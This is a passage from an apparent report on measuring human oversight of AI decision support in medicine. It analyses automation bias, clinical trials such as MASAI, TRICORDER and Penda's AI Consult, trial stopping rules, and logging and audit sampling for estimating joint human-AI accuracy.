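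These percentages directly measure r and s, and both are low. The inexperienced readers did not follow a fifth of the right suggestions and failed to correct four fifths of the wrong ones, so automation neglect and automation bias can occur in the same people during the same session. With an AI that is right in 70% of cases, the formula gives a joint accuracy of 61.7% for the inexperienced readers and 71.3% for the very experienced. The first figure is well below the AI's own accuracy and the second is slightly above it, almost entirely because the experienced readers caught more of the AI's errors.

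The drop from 79.7% to 19.8% doesn't show how the readers would have rated the 12 mammograms without a suggestion, so it doesn't by itself measure the size of automation bias, though people often treat it as if it does.

The main trial of wrong advice from a chatbot has the same gap. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in the use of language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received error-free recommendations, while the other received recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

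Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given some flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points, with an interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The first group ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%. These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those three, its top diagnosis was correct in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice.

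The doctors could choose whether to read the advice, and about 70% of the participants in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The average effect therefore includes people whom the errors could not have misled, and the effect on those who read the advice was probably larger. But the trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether an occasionally wrong chatbot is worse than none, which an organisation considering withdrawal needs to know.

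*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that tested a remedy with a newer model. In it, 72 doctors trained in AI received six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained serious errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate the recommendation was likely to be. The light was based on ratings from three language models from different families. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

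That is a useful gain, but the test favoured the traffic light. The researchers had put the errors in by hand, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. Errors that arise naturally often overlap between models, as Shi and colleagues found with Sonnet and Gemini. If all the models misread a case in the same way, the light would turn green for a wrong answer, and doctors might trust that answer more than they would have without the light.

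Another possible remedy is selective prediction, where the AI gives no prediction in doubtful cases. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared 125 clinicians who saw inaccurate predictions about patients with acute respiratory failure with 134 for whom the system withheld them. Clinicians who saw the wrong predictions chose the right treatment in 55% of cases, and those who didn't chose it in 62%, a difference that chance could explain. Withholding the predictions also led to more false negatives among clinicians new to AI, who may have taken the lack of a prediction to mean that nothing was wrong.

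### Errors that the AI makes by itself

Experiments in which the AI's errors occur naturally give different results on automation bias. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists read the same cases with and without a current AI model, four weeks apart. The model displayed a wrong diagnosis in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). In 93 of those 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the model's wrong diagnosis.

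Of the 93 readings in which the AI appeared to mislead the pathologist (78% of those where it could have), only 12 went from right to wrong. In the other 81, the pathologist had also been wrong when working without the AI. Some of the 12 might have changed anyway, because a pathologist who reads the same slide twice does not always reach the same diagnosis.

The pathologists corrected at most 27 of the model's 120 errors, so s was at most 22.5%. That is about as low as for the inexperienced mammogram readers, but here shared errors explain most of it and deference explains only a small part. Warning the pathologists about automation bias could have saved at most 12 diagnoses. To catch the rest, the hospital would have needed someone who could recognise what both the pathologist and the model had missed.

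### An AI that gets steadily worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) simulated a working system beginning to fail, which none of the experiments above did. Its 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in specialist training and 11 experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI's recommendations.

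The researchers edited the AI's recommendations by hand but told all participants that it had been 96% accurate in validation. The sounds came in four blocks of ten, and half the sounds in each block were abnormal. The AI was right on 90% of the sounds in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording than the audio, as an extra clue that something had broken.

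Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half had to classify the sound first and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. Requiring people to think a case through before they see the AI's answer is called cognitive forcing, and researchers have often proposed it as a cure for automation bias. Their initial answers also gave Schlicker and colleagues a record of that group's unassisted judgments.

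Joint accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Unassisted judgments did not get significantly worse over the same period, so tiredness or harder cases cannot easily explain the fall. From the second block on, participants with the AI were less accurate than participants had been before seeing it.

Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned the declining reliability without prompting, rising to 18 (37.5%) when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. The group that judged first also became less confident in their own initial answers, although those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants reacted to the growing disagreement with the AI by doubting themselves. The advertised accuracy of 96% would have encouraged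 this self-doubt.

The disagreement was large enough to detect. A doctor who is right 75% of the time alone, and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with a 90% accurate AI in about 30 of 100 cases and with an AI that is always wrong in 75. Software that counted these disagreements could have raised an alarm without access to the correct answers. This is one reason the organisation should monitor the AI too, rather than leaving it to the doctor alone.

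Cognitive forcing showed no sign of the benefit that the researchers had predicted. In the last block, participants who judged first gave correct final answers 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI first. With 24 people in each group, that gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm.

The last block also provides unusually clear evidence of automation bias. The AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so anyone who initially disagreed with it was right. Members of the judge-first group who then switched to the AI's answer gave up a correct judgment for an incorrect one. Having people answer first records their initial judgment but doesn't ensure that they keep it.

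### Testing whether r and s stay fixed

The results partly test the assumption that r and s stay the same as an AI deteriorates. In the last block the AI gave no right answers, so joint accuracy equals s, which is 58.3%. If s was the same in the first block, r must have been 84.0% there. With these values, the formula predicts joint accuracy for the two middle blocks.

| Block | AI right | Joint accuracy with r = 84.0% and s = 58.3% | Joint accuracy found |
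|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81.5% (used to set r) | 81.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 73.7% | Above the AI, below the unassisted baseline |
| 3 | 50% | 71.2% | Above the AI, below the unassisted baseline |
| 4 | 0% | 58.3% (used to set s) | 58.3% |

With these values, the pair should beat the AI only if the AI is less than about 78.5% accurate. This agrees with the results, since the pair lost to the AI in the first block and beat it in the other three. But this is a weak test, because many other values of r and s would have predicted the same wins and losses.

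There are also signs that s depends on the circumstances. In the last block it differed by 12.5 points between the two groups, although that gap is uncertain. The mismatched picture in that block may have made participants more suspicious, or it may have confused them. The first block contained only one AI error, so it gives almost no information about s by itself. The value of r in that block must have been between 79% and 91%, whatever s was.

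When the AI was right in 60% of cases, which is still better than chance, a person and the AI together were already less accurate than a person working alone. This is the more robust finding for an organisation setting a withdrawal threshold. Waiting for participants to report a problem would have taken much longer, since most of them never noticed one.

### Two standards for successful oversight

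Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful human oversight. One requires a person and the AI together to do better than the AI alone, and the other requires them to do no worse than people alone. Their participants failed the first standard while the AI was working well and the second once it was failing. They did not meet both standards in any of the four blocks, so they never achieved synergy.

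The first standard is a poor guide when an AI breaks down. In the last block, a participant who got a single heart sound right would have outperformed the AI. The second standard is a better guide to when to stop using a system, because it compares the pair with the likely fallback. However, a pair could meet it indefinitely even if the person were making an excellent AI's answers worse. The two standards protect against different losses, so an organisation has to say which loss its human reviewers are there to prevent.

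The experiment has limits. The decline was fast and always followed the same order, whereas a real fault might be subtle or come and go. The participants had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information. More than a third were still students, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants also didn't learn the right answers during the experiment, which Berger and colleagues would count as a handicap.

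### Feedback that people don't use

Another experiment suggests that feedback may not solve the problem. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had 105 doctors treat 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the doctor saw whether the patient had recovered.

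The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive and 56% of those it had labelled less sensitive. At the end they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both. Their average rating for the less sensitive group was 51, which was almost exactly right, but their average for the highly sensitive group was 69.5, which was too optimistic.

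The doctors' treatment choices made the false labels look true. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, against about 14 of the other 30. A doctor who compared the two totals would conclude that the AI had been right. The doctor could see that the label made no difference only by comparing the two groups' treated patients with each other, and their untreated patients with each other.

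In a second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether they received it or not. The doctors still gave it to 78% of patients with the favourable label and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, although the correct rating was zero. They had seen plenty of evidence against the drug, since on average they left about 19 patients with the unfavourable label untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered without it.

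Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the AI could have been reasonable. The doctors had no experience of the disease, nobody told them that the AI was untested, and medical training teaches people to respect established classifications. These reasons could justify the early treatment choices more easily than the ratings after 60 outcomes. The doctors were also anonymous volunteers on an online platform who reported their own profession, and they may have paid less attention than they would with real patients.

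This experiment complicates the argument for feedback. Berger and colleagues expect feedback to help when it is accurate and timely and the case contains useful clues. Like much feedback at work, the feedback these doctors received was quick and truthful but noisy, and it showed them only the results of the treatment they had chosen.

### From the laboratory to daily work

Laboratory values of r and s do not transfer directly to a working service, partly because researchers make errors common so that they can study them. The chatbot trials put errors in half the cases, while the lung pathology model was wrong in 2.3%. The 2025 chatbot trial implies that doctors are right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and about 62% with flawed advice. At those rates, an AI that is wrong in 6% of cases would lower their accuracy to 88.8%, a fall of less than two points, compared with more than 14 in the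 trial.

Accuracy could fall further in real use, because rare errors may be harder to catch. Someone who has seen an AI give hundreds of good answers has little reason to check the next one. A session of 40 heart sounds is also too short to reveal any loss of skill from long reliance on an AI. But people at work have sometimes caught faulty scores with the help of local knowledge that none of the experiments gave participants.

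The kind of error matters as well as the frequency. Researchers can insert mistakes into cases that participants would have got right, where automation bias is most likely to appear, but a deployed model tends to fail on cases that are also hard for people. An experiment with inserted errors may therefore exaggerate how often the AI misleads its users and miss the larger number of errors that people and the AI share.

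People also change how they use a system over months. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows radiologists who use an AI to find blood clots in the lungs during their ordinary work. Their patterns of agreement with the AI changed over time and differed widely between radiologists. An experiment that lasts one afternoon measures only how people treat an unfamiliar AI, but staff may have used a system for years by the time their organisation has to decide whether to withdraw it.

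## Randomised trials in working services

An organisation deciding whether to keep an AI needs to know how its decisions turn out with and without the system. A randomised trial inside a working service measures this directly. The trial assigns the AI to patients, staff or sites at random, so a difference in results that is too large to be luck must come from having it. Unlike most laboratory experiments, the trial also includes the usual mix of cases, the AI's actual mistakes at their actual rate, and staff with a full workload.

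In the terms used earlier, a trial estimates J minus h, the gap between joint accuracy and the unassisted baseline, without having to measure r or s. It can therefore show augmentation, but usually not synergy, because hardly any trial has a third group in which the AI decides alone. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, point to the ethical and legal uncertainty of letting an AI read mammograms by itself. The missing group matters less when deciding whether to withdraw a system, because the usual fallback is staff working without AI.

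Researchers can sometimes also get the AI-alone baseline by having the AI read cases without showing clinicians its results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study that did this with an AI reading mammograms as an independent third reader. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports that the AI alone performed on a par with two radiologists. But because the radiologists hadn't seen the AI's results, their verdicts can't show how they would have reacted to its advice.

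### How MASAI divided the reading

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the largest trial discussed here that measured patient outcomes. It enrolled almost 106,000 women in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

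The AI advised the radiologists as well as sorting the cases. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists looked at these marks only after reading the image without them. Radiologists had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so mostly the same radiologists worked with and without the AI.

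Lång and colleagues chose to show readers the scores because they expected the resulting bias to help, with fewer false alarms on low-risk images and fewer missed cancers on high-risk ones. But the radiologists did not simply defer to the AI. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, the AI placed 490 in the top 1% for risk. The radiologists recalled only 189 of these women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer.

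The same data give a rough idea of how the AI might have performed alone. If it had recalled everyone with a score of 10, it would have caught 208 of the 244 cancers that screening found in its group. It would also have recalled 2,875 women, more than three times the 861 that the radiologists recalled.

### What MASAI found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers and recalls for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, those found between a clear screening result and the next scheduled round.

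| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled but no cancer found | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with the AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened (interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings.

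Adding false alarms to interval cancers gives 854 mistakes with the AI and 858 without it, so overall accuracy is 98.4% in both groups. As in the invented office, the benefit appears only when the two kinds of error are counted separately.

### Why the interval cancers took years

A woman with a clear mammogram doesn't have a biopsy, so nobody knows at the time whether the radiologist missed a tumour. This is the selective labels problem again. Interval cancers reveal some of these misses, but only once they cause symptoms or a doctor finds them in some other way. The Swedish programme invites most women every 18 months to two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives December 2025 as the end of follow-up, three years after the last women joined.

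The wait was worthwhile because a higher detection rate doesn't show that screening misses fewer dangerous cancers. The AI might have found more slow-growing tumours while single reading missed more of the aggressive ones. To test for this, the researchers decided in advance that the AI procedure would be acceptable if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than standard reading. They set this limit, called a non-inferiority margin, with the saving in work in mind.

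The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with the AI, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the procedure passed narrowly. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower (82 against 93), but the difference could be due to chance. The results more firmly support the conclusion that radiologists can do a little over half the usual reading without a large rise in the cancers that screening misses.

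The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers, so extra detections raise it even if just as many cancers surface later. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group (93), its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

Screening with the AI found 76 more cancers than in the control group, but only 11 fewer surfaced afterwards. The two random groups were nearly equal in size and should have contained about the same number of tumours, so there is a difference of 65 to explain. The control group probably has some undetected tumours that will appear at a later screening. Some of the extra cancers found with the AI may also be ones that would never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. The results from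 Hernström and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, because 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and there was no increase in the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer, the kind most likely to be harmless. But as Sánchez notes, none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI's radiologists all worked at one centre, and nearly all had years of experience in breast imaging. A clinic with less experienced readers would take a bigger risk by giving up the second reading.

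### TRICORDER: a device that many practices stopped using

Radiologists in MASAI used the AI through their existing software. The British TRICORDER trial tested a separate device, a stethoscope that records the heart's sounds and electrical activity for 15 seconds. Three algorithms then check the recording for signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm) and valve disease.

Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomised 205 general practices. The stethoscopes and training went to 96 practices, while the other 109 carried on as usual. After a year, the practices with the device were diagnosing heart failure no more often than the others (rate ratio 0.94, interval 0.86 to 1.02).

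However, patients whom doctors examined with the AI stethoscope were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients examined without it, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. The ratio was 3.45 for atrial fibrillation and 1.92 for valve disease. The foundation, which helped fund the trial, also reported that 70% of the practices given the stethoscope had stopped using it or used it infrequently after 12 months. The researchers said this was because it added steps to appointments and did not connect well with electronic health records, according to Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, written for Imperial College London.

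### Effect when offered and accuracy when used

The 0.94 is the effect of offering the device. It compares all patients in the practices that received it with all patients in the practices that didn't, whether or not a doctor used it. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis. The 2.33 covers only the patients on whom doctors used the device, and those patients weren't chosen at random. A doctor is more likely to use a heart-failure detector if she already suspects heart failure, so these patients would probably have had more diagnoses anyway. Researchers can match them with similar patients, but only on characteristics that appear in the records.

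A rough calculation suggests that the device did not cause all of the difference. Doctors carried out 12,725 examinations with it. If 1% of those patients would have received a heart failure diagnosis without it, multiplying their rate by 2.33 would have added about 170 diagnoses. Medcalf gives 1,342 new cases for these practices, so 170 extra would have been a rise of around 14%, whereas the upper end of the trial's interval is a rise of only 2%. The 1% is a guess, and some patients may have had more than one examination, but the true rate would have to be far below 1% for the two results to agree.

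Neither figure measures the AI's accuracy. The British Heart Foundation reports that two thirds of the people flagged for heart failure did not have it. The share who did is close to the 30% of recalled women in MASAI's AI group who had cancer. A first test for an uncommon disease can be useful even if most of the people it flags do not have the disease. To judge the stethoscope, a health service would also need to know how many cases it missed.

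Low use reduces a tool's average benefit. In the invented office, staff make 26 fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases with the AI. If they opened its recommendation in only 30% of cases, and those cases were typical, they would make about 8 fewer. The loss would fall from 290 to about 261 instead of 192. A trial comparing offices with and without the AI might then detect no benefit, even though the tool worked just as well in the cases where staff used it.

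A result of no effect can mean that the AI doesn't help or that few people used it, and the organisation needs records of use to tell which. In TRICORDER, the records suggest that low use was the reason, but they don't prove that more use would have helped. They are still a reason to try fitting the device into appointments before giving up on it.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, had a similar problem with its language-model assistant, AI Consult. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version checks the notes automatically when a clinician moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow one offers optional advice. If the alert is red, the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing.

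Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Among patients reached by telephone, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of those in the group without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which supplied the model.

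A randomised trial followed, this time with treatment failure as its main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Clinical officers are practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of Kenya's primary care. Research assistants who did not know the group assignments telephoned patients over the 14 days after their visit. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing more urgent care, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

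Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. But after adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI. The interval around this estimate ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

The raw and adjusted figures can differ because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. If failure was more common in clinics with many AI patients, the raw comparison would make the AI look worse than it was. Even so, an estimate that changes direction after adjustment is weak support for the tool. The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failure, which was a large effect to expect.

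Expert reviewers who read the notes were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate in the AI group. But clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The same may be true of Korom and colleagues' error counts, which also relied on notes. This is a good reason to follow up patients as well as review their notes.

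Clinicians often did not fully follow the AI's automatic advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its red-alert outputs and judged 918 safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases. Like the radiologists who gave an accurate AI too little weight, these clinicians seem to have missed much of the benefit of the advice.

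### Who can stop a trial, and when

People in a trial may be worse off with the AI, so someone needs the authority to stop the trial early. In many medical trials this is a data and safety monitoring board, a group independent of the researchers that reviews results while the trial is running. A plan written before the trial starts sets out which outcomes to watch, when to review them, and sometimes what result should stop the trial.

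Fixing the plan for interim checks beforehand matters because frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If an AI makes no difference and researchers test once at the usual 5% level, they have a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there. If they test five times at equal intervals and stop at the first statistically significant result, the chance is about 14%. Boards therefore often require stronger evidence at early checks. The people running the trial generally don't see the interim comparison, since knowing which group was ahead could affect how they treat patients or when they choose to stop.

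The MASAI trial could be halted if screening in the AI group found as few as 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with a normal rate of about 5. The researchers checked after about 80,000 women had joined, found a rate of 6.1 and continued. The check was late and the limit was lenient, since at 3 per 1,000, screening would have found 80 fewer cancers than normal among the 40,000 women in the AI group. The team also monitored the overall recall rate for earlier warning, because recalls are known almost immediately and confirming a cancer takes longer. A fall below the usual recall rate of about 2.1% might mean that radiologists were overlooking cancers.

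TRICORDER's plan dealt more with failure to use the device than with harm. The trial's protocol (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025) scheduled a review after six months by a steering committee that didn't know which group was which. The committee could step in if use averaged fewer than five recordings per practice per month, or if differences in diagnostic testing threatened patient safety. Its options included repeat training and moving stethoscopes to other practices. The protocol had no rule for stopping at six months based on the main outcomes, because diagnoses take time to appear. At 12 months the committee could end the trial for futility, meaning that the device was making no worthwhile difference.

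The trigger for low use could miss a widespread drop in use, because a few enthusiastic practices can keep an average up. Over the year, the practices averaged about 11 examinations a month, more than twice the trigger, although most had stopped or nearly stopped by the end. A count of practices below five recordings would have shown the problem more clearly.

In the Kenyan trial, researchers had to report every serious adverse event to the safety board within 48 hours. The board reviewed the trial after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending it. The trial had no preset rule for stopping early because of a clear benefit. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 27 hospitalisations and 6 deaths to the AI, so the trial ran to its planned end.

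An early review of the first 1,000 patients can detect only severe harm from the totals alone. At a failure rate of 2%, those patients would include about 20 treatment failures. Even 20 failures in the AI group against 10 in the control group could be due to chance. Reviewers therefore also need to examine individual cases, because one death that clearly followed from bad advice may justify a halt long before the totals do.

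If a board recommends stopping for harm, the researchers or the trial's sponsor have to switch the AI off, tell the staff and follow up the patients already affected. This is easier in a trial than in ordinary use because the control group is already working without the AI, so the fallback is running and its current results are known. In Kenya, access to AI Consult depended on a clinician's login, so Penda could turn it off for some clinicians while the clinics stayed open.

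### What a trial can miss

Rare harms are the hardest to rule out. When none of n people suffers a harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For the 4,693 patients in the Kenyan trial's AI group, that upper limit is roughly one in 1,560. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, so a harm that common could affect four or five people a week if every clinician used the tool. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting modest differences in rare events such as death would have taken more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

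Trials need large samples to detect changes in even ordinary errors. In the invented office, the AI raises the number of positive cases caught from 80 to 88 per 100. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that improvement would need about 330 positive cases in each group. Since only one case in ten is positive, the trial would need about 6,600 cases in total, several times the caseload in the example.

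The AI is often out of date by the time a long trial reports its results. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, which *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was nearly the same for both versions, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The update therefore agrees more often with radiologists on the cancers they already detect, but there is little sign that it would catch more of those they miss.

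MASAI's researchers are storing its mammograms so that they can test later versions of the AI on them. These tests can show how a new version scores the images, but not how radiologists would respond to its scores. AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, which was already old when the trial's results appeared in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for one point in time and expect newer models to do better.

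Most trials are also too short to show how staff change. The Kenyan trial enrolled patients over 12 weeks, which was not long enough to show whether clinicians would lose skill at working unaided. In the earlier Penda study, the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid some mistakes before the AI pointed them out. In mammography, by contrast, Lång and colleagues suggest that evidence of safety could itself lead radiologists to rely on the AI too much.

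Once a trial ends and everyone gets the AI, the service no longer has a control group. It can still count its errors, but it has no current measure of how its staff would do without the system.

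## Estimating joint accuracy from records of use

An organisation that has never run a trial, or whose trial is over, has only the records of its ordinary work. These show each final decision, but often not whether it was right, and they never show what the staff would have decided in each case without the AI. The AI's own decision may be missing too. If a risk score was recorded before the caseworker opened the file, the office can later check the score's accuracy as though it had been the final decision. But when an engineer and a coding agent work through a task together, nobody can tell afterwards what the agent would have produced alone.

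To estimate joint accuracy from such records, staff have to add the correct answers. They also have to add unassisted decisions if they want to compare joint accuracy with the unassisted baseline. Both tasks take time, so much of the practical problem is choosing which cases to do them for.

### What to log

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The case as the person saw it | Lets someone else decide it again |
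| Model version and settings | Separates results before and after an update |
| The AI's output, with its confidence | Gives the AI-alone baseline once the truth is known |
| The person's first view, if taken | Shows which errors the AI caused and which it shared |
| The final decision and who made it | Gives joint accuracy, overall and for each reviewer |
| The reason for any override | Shows what the person knew that the AI did not |
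| Time spent | Exposes reviews too short to be real |
| The later outcome | Supplies the truth, where events reveal it |

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has a toolkit for auditing AI systems. The toolkit's *Human review* page asks organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends a written reason when the person agrees with the AI. If only overrides require a reason, agreeing takes less work than disagreeing, which gives busy caseworkers an incentive to agree.

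Having staff record a first view in a random subset of cases is enough to estimate how often they are right before seeing the AI's answer. The estimate may be too low, though, because people who know that advice is coming may put less effort into their first answer.

Review time is mainly useful for detecting files that were approved unread, such as one that takes two minutes to read but was approved in ten seconds. Even a ten-minute review of the same file may have involved little thought. Kulveit and colleagues warn against optimising for a signal taken from logs before checking that it measures what it is supposed to. Before setting a minimum review time, an office could check whether its slower reviews are more accurate.

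### Why override rates mislead

Staff at the hypothetical office override the AI in 72 of 1,000 cases (7.2%). Suppose the override rate falls to 2% the following year. The table gives two explanations that would each produce this rate in the log.

| | Excellent AI | Failing AI, inattentive staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, of 1,000 | 985 | 850 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 15 of 15 | 15 of 150 |
| Right answers spoilt | 5 | 5 |
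| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Joint accuracy | 99.5% | 86.0% |

In the second case the office would be doing worse than its staff did without the AI, but its manager might still read the low override rate as a sign that the AI was working well.

A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one. Two thirds of the office's 72 overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that frequent corrections don't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers.

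*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which reviewers sign off on decisions they lack the practical capacity to judge independently. Among other checks, it recommends measuring the quality of overrides. This is better than counting them, but it leaves out the AI errors that people accept. A caseworker who overrides the AI only once a year, when completely certain, will have a perfect override record while missing almost all of the AI's errors.

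Reviewers' own assessments of their performance are also not enough to establish joint accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular code.

### Audit samples

An audit sample is a set of decisions drawn at random and re-examined independently. The auditor works out the right answer for each one, and the office then compares that answer with the AI's output and the final decision. This gives estimates of r, the share of the AI's right answers that staff kept, and s, the share of its wrong answers that they corrected. In the example above, r is above 99% in both columns, but s is 100% in one and 10% in the other.

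The auditor should not see the AI's output or the staff's decision until the end, or the audit may repeat the bias it is supposed to detect. Auditors also make mistakes. If they misjudge a random 2% of cases, an office with a true error rate of 8.4% will appear to have an error rate of about 10.1%, because the auditors will wrongly mark some of its many correct decisions as errors.

The number of cases to audit depends on the error rate p and the margin of error m that the office will accept. At 95% confidence,

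n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

The office's error rate is 8.4%. For a margin of 1.5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.084 × 0.916 / 0.015², or about 1,314 cases. A margin of 3 points requires only 329. The first figure is larger than the office's caseload of 1,000 because the formula gives the sample needed to estimate the accuracy of a continuing process. To estimate what share of these 1,000 cases it got wrong, to within the same 1.5 points, the office would need to audit only 568.

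An audit large enough to estimate the overall error rate can still be too small to estimate the quantities that matter most. In 1,314 cases, the AI would give about 79 wrong answers, of which the staff would have corrected about 32. The estimate of s would be 40%, give or take 11 points, while r would be accurate to about 1 point. The audit would also find about 16 misses, which is consistent with a true rate of 7 to 20 per 1,000. The office's rule is to withdraw the system at 22 per 1,000, so even this audit would only just show that the system was safe to keep.

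The log can make auditing more efficient because it identifies which cases are overrides. The office could audit all 72 overrides and 300 of the 928 cases where staff accepted the AI's answer, counting each audited acceptance about three times to make up for those it skipped. For that year's cases, this would put s between roughly 31% and 55%, compared with about 24% to 56% if the same 372 audits were spread at random across all cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends auditing a sample of cases where people agreed with the AI, to look for rubber-stamping.

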